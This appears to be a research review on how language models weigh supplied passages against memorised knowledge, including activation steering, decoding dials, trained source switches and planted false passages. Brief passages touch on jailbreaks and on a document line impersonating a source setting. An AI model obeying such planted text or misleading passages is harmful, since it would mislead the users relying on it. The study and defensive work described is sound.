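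The evidence on misleading passages is harder to accept. Ye and colleagues report that TCR reduced harmful overrides by 29.3 points. But on a measure they label as better when lower, TCR scored 61.9 and a plain prompt scored 19.5, so either the label or the claim must be wrong. Pham Van and Tran later tested TCR on a similar Llama model, subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. TCR scored 17.0, below the plain prompt's 27.5.

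### What a good judge would need

All these methods need some signal of the model's knowledge. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models can often predict which questions they are likely to get right, but are frequently overconfident, especially on unfamiliar kinds of material. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not show which answers to trust. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer.

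False passages are most dangerous when the model has no knowledge to check them against. When Lai and Huang let models choose which source to follow, GPT-5.1 gave the planted false answer 92.0% of the time for events after its training, compared with 42.7% for older events. Relying on passages about the newer events is reasonable, because doing so gave the model 86.9% accuracy when the passages were true. But the model's judgment then offers little protection on recent events, for which people most need retrieval.

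A model also lacks a fact about the product it is part of. Pham Van and Tran point out that a sound decision depends on how often each source is right when the two conflict. In a slightly simplified form, with $E$ as the evidence from one question and its passage:

$$\frac{P(\text{text right} \mid E)}{P(\text{model right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{text right})}{P(\text{model right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{text right})}{P(E \mid \text{model right})}$$

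Suppose the evidence favours the model's answer by 3 to 1. If an airline's policy pages are right in 19 conflicts for every one in which the model is right, the odds still favour the page by 19 to 3. On a web forum where the two are right equally often, the same evidence should lead the model to keep its own answer. The model cannot tell from a single question and passage which situation it is in. I think this is the most serious objection to leaving the decision entirely to the model, because better self-knowledge would not remove it. Pham Van and Tran's own system asks the user to state how often the context is right, which adds a setting to the model's judgment.

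Defenders can reply that current models judge badly partly because of how people prompt them. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read a false passage before answering, it gave the right answer to only 8.2% of the questions it could answer unaided. When Pham Van and Tran had it first write down what it knew, the figure rose to 67.0%. This didn't help where the model lacked the knowledge. On questions about housing law, which the model mostly got wrong, their full system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

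A warning can help too. Lai and Huang found that telling models to check a passage and then answer from it made them lose many correct answers. A prompt warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of those answers on older events, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the original prompt's. But the new prompt also gave the model's own knowledge precedence, so the result supports explicit instructions at least as well as it supports relying on the model's judgment.

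### Why an operator may still want a rule

Even if the model's judgment were more accurate on average, an operator might prefer a rule that it can state in advance. For example, if the model learned the airline's old 30-day refund period from many web pages, it may be confident enough to reject the new, shorter one. An employee who finds the error can't fix it by editing the supplied page, because that page is already correct. A fixed rule to follow the supplied text would prevent this if the model reliably obeyed it.

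Labelling the policy as authoritative may not be enough. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting text summaries, figures and forecasts from outside tools. The models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable, and different models handled the conflicts differently. An operator that switched models could therefore get different answers from the same documents.

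The methods above also have a limit that greater accuracy would not remove. They count an answer as correct if it is true of the world, but someone who wants to check what a forged document states, or wants a faithful summary of it, needs the answer "England". Neither the passage nor the model's confidence shows what the person is trying to do.

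## The case for an explicit instruction, and how models are trained to obey it

The case for an explicit setting is that the task determines whether a model should follow the supplied text or its own knowledge, and the person who sets the task knows what it is. Someone who asks where Paris is, for example, knows whether they are checking a forged document or planning a trip, and can tell the model in fewer than ten words.

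A setting would also remove the main drawback of a fixed rule, because the newspaper reader could change the instruction without removing the article from the prompt. The airline could still set its help service to answer from the policy pages, and if the model obeys, the replies would be as predictable as under a fixed rule.

According to Minder and colleagues, a model should rely on its context when it labels texts for a researcher, picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt, or answers from retrieved documents. They say it should rely on the context less when the prompt contains misinformation, irrelevant passages or a jailbreak, which is text written to get around the model's built-in restrictions. Jailbreaks fit the argument for an explicit instruction less well, because the user wants the model to follow the text. The developer or operator would have to control the setting instead.

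The newspaper example also shows a limit of a two-way switch. If the reader asks for criticisms of the article's argument, the model needs both the article and its own knowledge of the issue, but the switch lets it use only one. Minder and colleagues' switch suits questions that either source could answer alone, such as where Paris is. They leave datasets that combine the two sources to future work.

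### One passage, two instructions, two right answers

To train and test such a switch, Minder and colleagues designed a task they call controllable context sensitivity. Each passage and question appears twice, with a different instruction and a different target answer. In one example, the passage describes Bamako as "the capital of Lima" and places it in Peru. The model has to complete the phrase "Bamako, the capital of".

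| Setting as a sentence | Setting as a number | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only consider the context in answering the query. | Context weight: 1 | Lima |
| Ignore the context in answering the query. | Context weight: 0 | Mali |

Since the passage and the question are identical in both versions, only the setting shows which answer is right. A model that always answered from the text, or always from memory, would get half of the training examples wrong, so it has to use the setting to do better. The design also avoids a problem that Goyal and colleagues found in ordinary instruction tuning, where examples that a model can answer from memory gradually train it to neglect the document, because answering from memory fails here whenever the instruction is to consider only the context.

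An explicit instruction distinguishes this approach from training a model to judge for itself. The method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, for example, has no explicit switch. After training, the learned probabilities determine which source the model follows, and a user can't select one.

The training passages came from BaseFakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that a language model wrote to support false facts. It covers 23 kinds of relation, such as a country's capital or the company behind a product. Minder and colleagues trained three small models from 2024, Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Gemma-2 9B, on 2,048 examples. They used ordinary next-token prediction, which teaches a model to make the target answer more likely.

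Minder and colleagues kept the cost of training low with QLoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged, stores them in compressed form, and trains small matrices added alongside them. They added these matrices only to the attention components, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text. With 16 examples per update, one pass through the training set takes only 128 updates. An operator that runs an open model could afford this training, but one that rents a closed model depends on what the developer offers.

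The passages in this training set all support false answers, so "Ignore the context" always comes with a wrong passage, and a model may partly learn to avoid whatever name the passage contains. Such a model would also reject a true passage, although someone who asks it to use its own knowledge would still want "Mali" when the passage correctly says "Mali". Adding true passages and irrelevant ones, as Li and colleagues did for their fixed rule, would discourage this shortcut.

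### Scoring both settings together

An average over the two settings would be misleading. A model that always follows the text scores 100% under "only consider the context" and 0% under "ignore the context", for an average of 50%, even though the setting has no effect on it. Minder and colleagues therefore use pair accuracy, which counts a passage and question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both settings:

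$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i \, K_i$$

$N$ is the number of pairs. $C_i$ is 1 if the model gives the passage's answer when told to use the context, and 0 otherwise. $K_i$ is 1 if it gives the real answer when told to ignore the context, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only when both answers are right, so the model that always follows the text scores 0%.

Suppose a model is right 92% of the time under one setting and 90% under the other. Out of 100 pairs, it makes 8 errors under the first setting and 10 under the second. If the 8 errors fall on pairs that it also gets wrong under the second setting, 90 pairs remain correct. If no pair has both errors, only 82 do. Pair accuracy therefore lies between 82% and 90%, and the two separate scores can't show where. In general, for accuracies $p$ and $q$:

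$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; \text{PairAcc} \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

The score depends on knowledge as well as obedience. A model that never learned where Bamako is will fail the pair even if it ignores the passage as instructed.

The table gives each model's pair accuracy in percent. All the models are versions that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. "Examples" means the prompt contained ten worked examples and the model had no further training.

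| Model | Untrained: sentence | Untrained: number | Examples: sentence | Examples: number | Fine-tuned: sentence | Fine-tuned: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 45 | 6 | 92 | 56 | 95 | 94 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 11 | 3 | 36 | 42 | 92 | 92 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 44 | 14 | 85 | 36 | 84 | 85 |

Fine-tuning brought all three models to between 84% and 95%. Ten examples in the prompt worked about as well for Llama and Gemma when the setting was written as a sentence, but much worse for Mistral. An operator who can't train a model may therefore get a usable switch from examples alone, but would have to test it on that model.

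Fine-tuning also worked on the base versions of the models, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They got no pairs right before fine-tuning and between 78% and 97% after it. So a model can learn to obey this setting without already being a good assistant.

Minder and colleagues discuss results of about 90% for the fine-tuned Llama and about 88% for the version with ten examples, but their charts show 95% and 92%. The abstract's range of 85 to 95% and the labels on several other charts agree with the higher figures. The lower figures may come from an earlier run, but this is a guess based on a footnote that corrects other results from a previous version of the paper. Both sets of figures are well above the untrained model's 45%.

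### Where the trained switch weakens

A model that does well on the kind of question used in training may have learned a method that works only on that kind. Minder and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned models on two other kinds of question without further training. The first kind needed an extra step of reasoning. For example, the context places London in France and Tunis in the same country as London, and the model must say which country Tunis is in. The second kind was arithmetic with altered numbers. If the context reads "5 = 9", then (5 + 1) / 2 is 5 according to the context and 3 according to ordinary arithmetic.

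| Llama-3.1 8B, setting as a sentence | Untrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Questions like those in training | 45 | 95 |
| Two-step questions | 35 | 92 |
| Arithmetic | 31 | 53 |

Llama did nearly as well on the two-step questions as on the original ones but solved only about half of the arithmetic pairs. Gemma also did about as well on the two-step questions, while Mistral did much worse on both new kinds.

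Minder and colleagues partly explain the poor arithmetic by noting that the models follow the context more reliably when they can copy the answer from it. The models do better when the context gives the whole result, such as "(5 + 1) / 2 = 7", than when it changes only one step, such as "5 + 1 = 8", and leaves them to finish the calculation.

Many real questions need this kind of calculation. Suppose the airline's policy allows refunds within 14 days, and a passenger asks on 20 March about a ticket bought on 3 March. The policy doesn't state the answer, so the model has to take the 14-day limit from the text, count 17 days between the dates and compare the two. If it reverts to the old 30-day limit partway through, it will wrongly promise a refund, and the operator's setting will have failed even though the model had the right text. High pair accuracy on capital cities is weak evidence that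 a model will answer such questions correctly.

Longer answers also make the switch harder to measure. Pair accuracy works well here because "Lima" and "Mali" have the same form, so a program can check both the same way. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a comparison that failed because the prompts at the two extremes of reliance on context produced replies in different formats, and the scoring program recognised answers better in one format than in the other. The scores therefore couldn't show the effect of changing the instruction. An operator comparing a chatbot's two settings could make the same mistake if one setting produced a bare fact and the other a paragraph of explanation.

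The same study shows how a source instruction can make documents appear more useful than they are. Supplying Wikidata facts as context greatly improved accuracy, even though those facts were almost certainly in the model's training data. This was partly because the prompt without context forbade the model to use its own knowledge. In an earlier clinical study by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, the model was allowed to use its own knowledge, and supplying facts helped only when they were missing from its training data. Anyone who reports how much a document helps therefore needs to state whether the model was allowed to use its own knowledge when it had no document.

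### A sentence, a number or a reserved token

A developer also has to decide how to express the setting in the prompt. Before instruction tuning became common, developers often used special tokens, symbols reserved for triggering a particular behaviour. Models now have to infer the behaviour from ordinary language. He et al. observe that this lets people ask for many more things but makes requests more ambiguous. For example, "Use the article" could mean to use only the article or just to start from it.

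He and colleagues attribute models' failure to obey clear instructions about sources to the training data. Their model keeps to the supplied statements because they trained it on instructions that require this. If they are right, ordinary sentences can control which source a model uses, as long as the training examples give those sentences a precise meaning.

The number that Minder and colleagues use is similar to a special token, because the models could barely follow "Context weight: 1" before training. Llama got 6% of the pairs right with the number, compared with 45% with the sentence. After training, the difference was one percentage point. A developer can therefore choose nearly any code for the setting and teach it to a model with a couple of thousand examples.

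The choice still affects how well the training carries over from one format to the other. Llama models trained with the number also did well when the setting was a sentence, but those trained with the sentence had trouble with the number. Minder and colleagues explain that the model could already follow sentences but may not have been able to interpret the number. Mistral had more trouble than Llama, and Gemma had less. Training on the number therefore looks better for a developer who wants to offer both a button and free wording.

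Despite its name, the context weight is a binary setting. The models were trained only on 0 and 1, so no example showed them what "Context weight: 0.5" should produce. When a question has two incompatible answers, it isn't obvious whether 0.5 should mean following the text half of the time, following it only when it is plausible, or mentioning both answers.

Both formats also put the setting in the same prompt as the passage. A document could contain the line "Context weight: 1", and the model would have to work out which line was the real setting. A reserved token is safer in this respect because a program can remove every copy of it from a document before the model reads the text. Removing every sentence that might act as an instruction is much harder.

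Self-RAG, one of the methods compared in *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), already uses special tokens for retrieving documents and criticising answers. But the model writes these tokens itself, so they reflect its own judgment about sources. For a source setting, a person or a product would have to insert the token, and the model would have to obey it. Simply training on examples with documents beat Self-RAG and the other methods in that comparison by an average of 5.9 points across 11 datasets. This result reflects how well the models use documents, but does not show how well a token would work as a switch.

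### A switch between two models

A developer could also put the switch outside the model, where text in a document can't change it. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026), a later version of the same work, Lee, Yoon and colleagues trained one model on instructions and responses accompanied by relevant passages, and another on instructions and responses alone. A simple program called a router sends a question to the first model if the prompt includes a passage, and to the second if it doesn't.

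Llama-3.1 8B relied more on supplied passages when it had been trained with them. While answering questions from Natural Questions, the model trained with passages attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the tokens it wrote. For the model trained without passages, the figure was 23.6%, and it attended mostly to its own earlier words. On questions whose passages contradict known facts, the model trained with passages gave the passage's answer 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the other. But the model trained with passages did worse when there was no passage and it had to rely on memory.

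This depended on training the model to predict the response but not the passage that came before it. When Lee and colleagues trained it to predict both, its score on the contradictory passages fell from 72.3% to 47.0%, lower than that of the model that had seen no passages in training. They suggest that a model trained to predict the passages stores their contents in its parameters instead of learning to consult them.

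The usual alternative is to train a single model on a mix of both kinds of example. Lee and colleagues tried several proportions and found that an even split gave the best balance. The table compares this approach with the router, averaged over nine datasets and over questions with and without passages. In one version, they trained only small added matrices, so an operator could store one large model with two small additions.

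| Llama-3.1 8B | Single model, mixed training | Two models and a router |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters trained | 55.6 | 56.7 |
| Small added matrices only | 53.0 | 54.5 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that separate models are often better in practice. The gain is only 1.1 to 1.5 points, though, and separation may not account for all of it. They trained every model on the same total number of examples, so an evenly mixed model saw half as many of each kind as the corresponding specialist did. A fairer test would train the mixed model on as many examples as the two specialists saw together.

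The results also provide little evidence about conflicts between a passage and a model's own knowledge, because Lee and colleagues left the contradictory passages out of the routing test. They did so because a model can't be expected to give a false answer when it has no passage to take it from. They also assumed throughout that the supplied text was reliable and relevant. Their router therefore always uses the model that favours passages when there is a passage, without letting the operator or user choose.

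A button could easily control the router, with "use my document" selecting one model and "use your own knowledge" the other. But selecting the second model would not be enough to make the system ignore a document, because that model, which had no training on passages, still gave the passage's false answer in 60.7% of the contradictory cases. The product would also have to remove the document from the prompt, which would work for the question about Paris but would again leave the newspaper reader without an article to discuss.

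## Dials inside the model and in its output probabilities

A dial is a number that a program applies to the model's internal activity or to its output probabilities. Unlike a setting written into the prompt alongside the passage, it can't be imitated by a line in a document. It can also take any value within a range, while a prompt setting usually has only two positions. That would suit cases where the supplied text deserves partial trust, such as a help service whose pages are mostly up to date.

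### A single direction at layer 16

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one updates the list by adding to its values. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. Steering means changing some of these numbers while the model runs. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model returns to its usual behaviour when the steering stops.

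The list defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. If the point's position along one direction determines which source the model uses, a program can change the source by moving the point along that direction without changing anything else.

Minder and colleagues looked for such a direction in the Llama model that they had fine-tuned to obey a source instruction. They used the model's paired prompts, which differ only in that instruction. In one pair, the passage reads "The capital of France is London". They recorded what the attention components produced at the last token of one prompt, then inserted it while the model processed the other. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer from "London" to "Paris" or the reverse. "London" had a low probability until after layer 24,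 which suggests that the earlier layers determine which source to use and the later ones retrieve the answer.

The researchers then narrowed the edit to one direction at the end of layer 16. Let $h_t$ be the activations for the prompt being edited, $h_s$ those for its partner, and $u$ a direction of length 1. The product $u^\top h$ gives the position of $h$ along $u$. The edit replaces one prompt's position with the other's:

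$$\tilde{h} = h_t + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_t)\,u$$

They kept the model's parameters frozen and trained only $u$, adjusting it until the swap made the model give the partner prompt's answer. In a final step, they dropped both the partner and the instruction, and set the position to a constant $c$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

The model should answer from the context when $c = 6$ and from its own knowledge when $c = -6$. The table gives pair accuracy.

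| Version of Llama-3.1 8B | Instruction in the prompt | No instruction, position fixed at ±6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Untuned instruct model | Well below 73% | 73% |
| Base model, no examples | 0% | 0% |

In the fine-tuned model, steering scored 12 points lower than an instruction, a small loss for changing one coordinate in one layer. The result in the untuned model is more surprising, because the direction came from a different version of Llama and still worked much better than an instruction. Fine-tuning therefore probably taught the model to use a control it already had. Minder and colleagues found further support when they compared versions of the model. Pair accuracy tended to be higher in versions where the two instructions produced positions further apart along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908.

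The base model failed because it had no training in following instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering the base model worked better than steering the fine-tuned model. The direction had relatively little effect in a base model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because that model's parameters had moved furthest from those of the model where the researchers found the direction. Gemma and Mistral have similar directions, but researchers have to find each model's direction separately.

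### How many answers steering changes

Minder and colleagues call the direction a knob, but their accuracy figures cover only two positions. Lou and colleagues tried many positions, using a simpler recipe that needs no fine-tuning. They ran a model on questions alone and again on the same questions preceded by a conflicting passage. The average activations for the questions alone, minus the average with passages, give a direction $v$. Steering then adds a multiple of it at the last token of the prompt:

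$$h' = h + s\,v$$

A positive $s$ pushes the model towards its own knowledge, and a negative $s$ pushes it towards the context. The researchers compared the two averages at each layer and chose the layer where the averages pointed in the most different directions, which was layer 10 in Llama-3.1 8B.

On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, steering Llama toward its own knowledge raised the share of answers based on that knowledge from 33.7% to 56.8%. Steering it toward the passage raised the share based on the passage from 49.4% to 55.5%. In each direction, more than four in ten replies still failed to follow the requested source, counting replies that mentioned both answers as failures. The effect of steering toward own knowledge varied a lot between models, raising the share from 32.8% to 80.9% in Gemma-2 9B but only from 46.5% to 54.6% in Qwen3-8B.

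Some answers did not change at all. Given a passage that placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, Llama answered "Africa" at every strength that Lou and colleagues list, up to 3. At 3, it also praised the coast's "unique geology and geography".

Intermediate strengths sometimes produced a reply that mentioned both answers. One passage dated the first Ninja Turtles to 1999. As the strength increased, Llama's reply changed from "1999" to "The first comic was published in 1984, not 1999" and then to "1984". The middle reply is arguably the most useful because it shows the reader the conflict, but an intermediate strength is not guaranteed to produce one like it. Lou and colleagues found smooth curves when they averaged over many questions, but caution that individual answers may not change smoothly.

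Steering also lowers accuracy when there is no conflict to resolve. With the conflicting text removed, the unsteered model answered all the questions in four test sets correctly. Steering towards its own knowledge lowered accuracy to between 80.8% and 98.0%, and steering towards the context lowered it to between 85.5% and 91.7%. The drop from steering a model towards its own knowledge is odd, and suggests that the steering direction affects more than the choice of source. Steering too strongly does more damage. In a transfer test on MacNoise, Lou and colleagues counted 1,047 valid replies without steering, 749 at the chosen strength of 1.6, and 159 at 2.0.

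An earlier approach switched off parts of the model instead. Each attention component has many heads, which gather information from earlier tokens. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found heads in the middle and later layers that retrieve the memorised answer and others that copy the answer from the passage. To measure a head's contribution, they ran the model on a false sentence such as "The capital of France is Rome", then on the same sentence with "Rome" replaced by a meaningless token. They inserted one head's activity from the second run into the first and measured how the model's preference between "Rome" and "Paris" changed. Their method, PH3, then sets the output of the heads that favour the unwanted source to zero.

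Across eight models, PH3 raised the average rate of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7% by removing one set of heads, and the rate of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8% by removing another. These figures are for questions about capitals, which Jin and colleagues also used to choose the heads. On questions about continents, removing the same heads raised GPT-2 XL's rate of memorised answers only from 41.5% to 53.1%. The models all date from 2023 or before, and several could barely follow instructions. When Jin and colleagues told GPT-2 XL to answer from memory, its rate of memorised answers about capitals fell from 59.2% to 12.5%. They did not test how removing heads affects the models' other abilities, and they warn that the heads may serve other purposes.

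Steering a model to follow supplied text may be easier than steering it to use its own knowledge. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built a steering direction from passages in which the same false answer was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. Models copied from the context at a steering strength of 3, but needed a strength of 30 to recall a memorised answer. Steering could induce copying at the subject, at the false answer in the passage, or at the last token. It restored recall only at the false answer, and doing so made the output much less fluent. This way of restoring recall would be hard to use in a product, because the product would first have to identify which words of a document are false.

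"Easier" here means that a weaker push is enough and damages the text less, not that the success rate is higher. With the question placed first, Gemma2-2B's best score on one test was 66% for recall and 34% for copying. The prompt also included an instruction to copy an answer from the context whenever there was one, which may have created part of the asymmetry. The largest models had only 2 billion parameters. In the larger Llama model that Lou and colleagues tested, steering towards the model's own knowledge produced a change of 23 points, compared with 6 for steering towards the context, although context answers started from a higher level.

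### Whether the model normally chooses this way

A program can change an answer by pushing activations along a direction that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose, so successful steering does not show how an unedited model chooses between its sources. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) tests this by changing only how authoritative a false claim sounds. One prompt contained "The grass is definitely purple", and another described the same claim as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident version 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

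They estimated an authority direction from prompts whose claims agreed with the model's own knowledge. Adding four times this direction to Qwen's activations on the rumour prompts raised the share it followed from 14% to 76%. This is ordinary steering, and it shows only that the direction can control the answer.

To find out whether it normally does, Shih and colleagues swapped positions between matched confident and rumour prompts, as Minder and colleagues had done with their paired instructions. Each prompt thus received a value that occurs naturally in the model. They repeated the swap at eight layers and measured how much of the original gap it closed. In this formula, $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the rates of following confident claims and rumours, and the primes mark the rates after the swap:

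$$\text{gap closure} = \frac{(p'_L - p_L) + (p_H - p'_H)}{p_H - p_L}$$

The swap closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, while swaps along random directions closed almost none. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30 to 68% of the effect of authority. But if the direction carried the whole effect, each group would take on the other's rate, which would count as closing 200% of the gap. On average, each group moved only 15 to 34% of the way to the other's rate. The direction contributes to the model's normal choice, but something else must carry most of authority's influence.

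The direction also transferred poorly to other tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from the colour questions closed 9%. Shih and colleagues then inserted values from the colour prompts along the materials direction, which closed 68%. So a value measured on one task still worked on another when inserted along a direction learned for the new task.

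For facts about states and countries, a borrowed direction distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but swapping values along it at any single layer barely changed which source the model used. Changing the wording shifted that choice by 45 to 49 percentage points. The experiments did not include swapping at several layers together on these facts, which had worked on the other tasks. A model's position along a direction is thus an unreliable sign of which source it is about to use.

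This makes Minder and colleagues' knob harder to interpret. They also swapped naturally occurring values, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than adding an arbitrary amount would be. But they trained the direction specifically to make the swap succeed, so it may be effective in a swap even if the model rarely uses it otherwise.

Operators may not care whether a dial matches the model's usual mechanism, as long as it works. But a dial tuned on capital cities may not work on refund policies, so operators would have to test it on their own documents. Lou and colleagues' direction, learned on NQ-Swap, raised Llama's own-knowledge answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact, another collection of altered facts.

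### Adjusting the output probabilities

Other dials leave the activations alone and adjust the probabilities that the model produces. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the best-known method, context-aware decoding. It runs the model with and without the passage, which gives each candidate token $y$ two probabilities, $p_{\text{ctx}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{pri}}(y)$. Their ratio measures how much the passage raised or lowered that candidate. The method multiplies the ordinary probability by a power of this ratio:

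$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{ctx}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{pri}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\tau = 1 + \alpha$, this is the formula of Adaptive Regime Routing, except that a person chooses $\alpha$ and the same value applies to every token.

With only two possible answers, the formula becomes simple arithmetic. Suppose the passage claims that London is the capital of France, and the model gives "London" a probability of 60% with the passage and 10% without it, with "Paris" taking the rest. The odds of London against Paris are then 1.5 with the passage and 1/9 without. Dividing $q(\text{London})$ by $q(\text{Paris})$ removes the unknown constant and leaves

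$$O = O_{\text{ctx}}\left(\frac{O_{\text{ctx}}}{O_{\text{pri}}}\right)^{\alpha} = 1.5 \times 13.5^{\,\alpha}$$

| Strength $\alpha$ | Odds of London | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 85% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 60% |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| −1 | 1/9 | 10% |

With the dial at 0, the model reads the passage as usual. At −1, the passage's effect cancels out, as if the document had been deleted. If the program always picks the most probable token, the answer changes from "London" to "Paris" at about −0.16, and lowering the dial further has no visible effect. The answer changes at a different setting for each question, so results over thousands of questions can shift gradually even though each individual answer changes abruptly.

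Shi and colleagues designed the method to make models more faithful to the context, which requires positive strengths. It improved LLaMA's factuality scores in summarisation by 14.3% without any training. Jin and colleagues object that it cannot directly increase a model's use of its own knowledge. That is true of the method as published, though the formula allows negative strengths.

The method applies the same strength throughout, so it also alters tokens unrelated to any conflict. Some later methods therefore check for a conflict first. One, described in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), leaves decoding unchanged when it predicts no conflict and otherwise adjusts the strength as it generates text.

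CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), combines conflict detection with a dial that a person can set. It measures the model's uncertainty by entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. The confidence gain is the entropy before reading the passage minus the entropy after:

$$CG = H(p_{\text{pri}}) - H(p_{\text{ctx}})$$

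In the London example, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97 bits, so the gain is −0.50. A negative gain means that the passage made the model less sure, and CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict. Only then does it adjust the token, giving each leading candidate a new score with a single parameter $\lambda$ (the paper's $\alpha$) between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda \log p_{\text{pri}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\log\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{pri}}(y)}$$

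At $\lambda = 1$, the model answers from its own knowledge, and London gets 10%. At $\lambda = 0$, only the passage's influence counts, and London gets 93%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, $p_{\text{pri}}$ cancels out, so London gets 55%, close to the original 60%, and the candidates stay in the same order as in ordinary reading.

The experiments fit this arithmetic. On questions with altered passages, Llama-3 8B's memorisation ratio (memorised answers as a share of memorised plus substituted answers) rose from 9.9% at $\lambda = 0$ to 71.9% at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it was 42.1%, close to the 43.5% without CK-PLUG. The 42.1% figure is given as the baseline in the paper's abstract, but the results table lists it under $\lambda = 0.5$.

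Even at $\lambda = 1$, 22.5% of Llama's replies matched the false passage. CK-PLUG's method of detecting conflicts could explain some of these. If a persuasive passage, the kind most likely to mislead, raised the probability of "London" to 95%, the entropy would fall to 0.29 bits and the gain would be positive. With the cutoff at zero, CK-PLUG would then leave the token alone, whatever the dial's setting. A user who had turned the dial fully towards the model's own knowledge would still get "London".

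Removing the detection step is worse, though. At $\lambda = 0$, 82.4% of Llama's replies with detection contained one of the two expected answers, compared with 53.8% without it. Replies can be garbled even with detection. In a printed example, the passage falsely names Montreal as the Habsburg capital. Llama's reply at $\lambda = 0$ repeats "Montreal" but also contains "Dynastyczal", and "Pragma" in place of Prague. Dividing by $p_{\text{pri}}$ favours tokens to which the model would otherwise assign low probability, probably including misspellings.

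CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which uses the model's own confidence to set $\lambda$ to $H_{\text{ctx}}/(H_{\text{pri}} + H_{\text{ctx}})$, or 0.67 in the London example. With ordinary retrieved documents, this mode raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 43.1% to 46.7% on questions that require combining several facts, but slightly lowered its accuracy at checking claims.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

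Context-aware decoding amplifies the change a passage makes to a model's output probabilities, so it has little effect when that change is small. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, found this problem in a large Llama model. They asked models two-option questions about altered facts and scored how often they chose the passage's answer, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives harder conflicts more weight. On one question set, context-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered Llama-3-70B's from 38.1 to 37.0.

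Their alternative, CSKS, takes the signal from two much smaller models. They fine-tuned one to follow the context and the other to keep to its own knowledge, using 7,568 examples for each. All three models then read the passage and the question. If $D_L$, $D_P$ and $D_N$ are the next-token scores of the large model, the context-following model and the memory-following model, the adjusted probabilities are

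$$\text{softmax}\big[D_L + k\,(D_P - D_N)\big]$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities and $k$ is the dial. Suppose a stubborn large model gives London odds of 1/8 after reading the passage and 1/9 before. Context-aware decoding at strength 0.5 would raise the probability of London only from 11.1% to 11.7%. If the two small models give London odds of 9 and 1/9, CSKS at $k = 0.5$ multiplies the large model's odds by $\sqrt{81} = 9$ and raises London to 53%.

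| Score for following the passage | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| CSKS | 66.7 | 89.3 |

Negative values of $k$ have the opposite effect. At −2, Llama's score fell by 15.9 points and Qwen's by 32.8. Large adjustments in either direction reduced accuracy on general-knowledge tests, where Qwen scored 86.5% without steering, 85.0% at −2 and 83.1% at 2. Even at 2, the large model kept most of its advantage over the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 76.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that helper models with 3 billion parameters steered the 72-billion-parameter model about as well as those with 7 billion did, while those with half a billion had little effect.

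### What access each dial requires

Lou and colleagues compared most of these dials on the same test, so their strengths are easier to judge than they would be from separate papers. The table lists the results for Llama-3.1 8B on NQ-Swap and what a person needs to operate each dial.

| Dial | Own-knowledge answers | Context answers | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 49.4% | None |
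| Minder and colleagues' direction | 53.5% | 52.3% | The model's parameters |
| Lou and colleagues' direction | 56.8% | 55.5% | The model's parameters |
| PH3 | 48.3% | 52.4% | The model's parameters |
| Context-aware decoding | Not tested | Not tested | Output probabilities |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% | 53.4% | Output probabilities |
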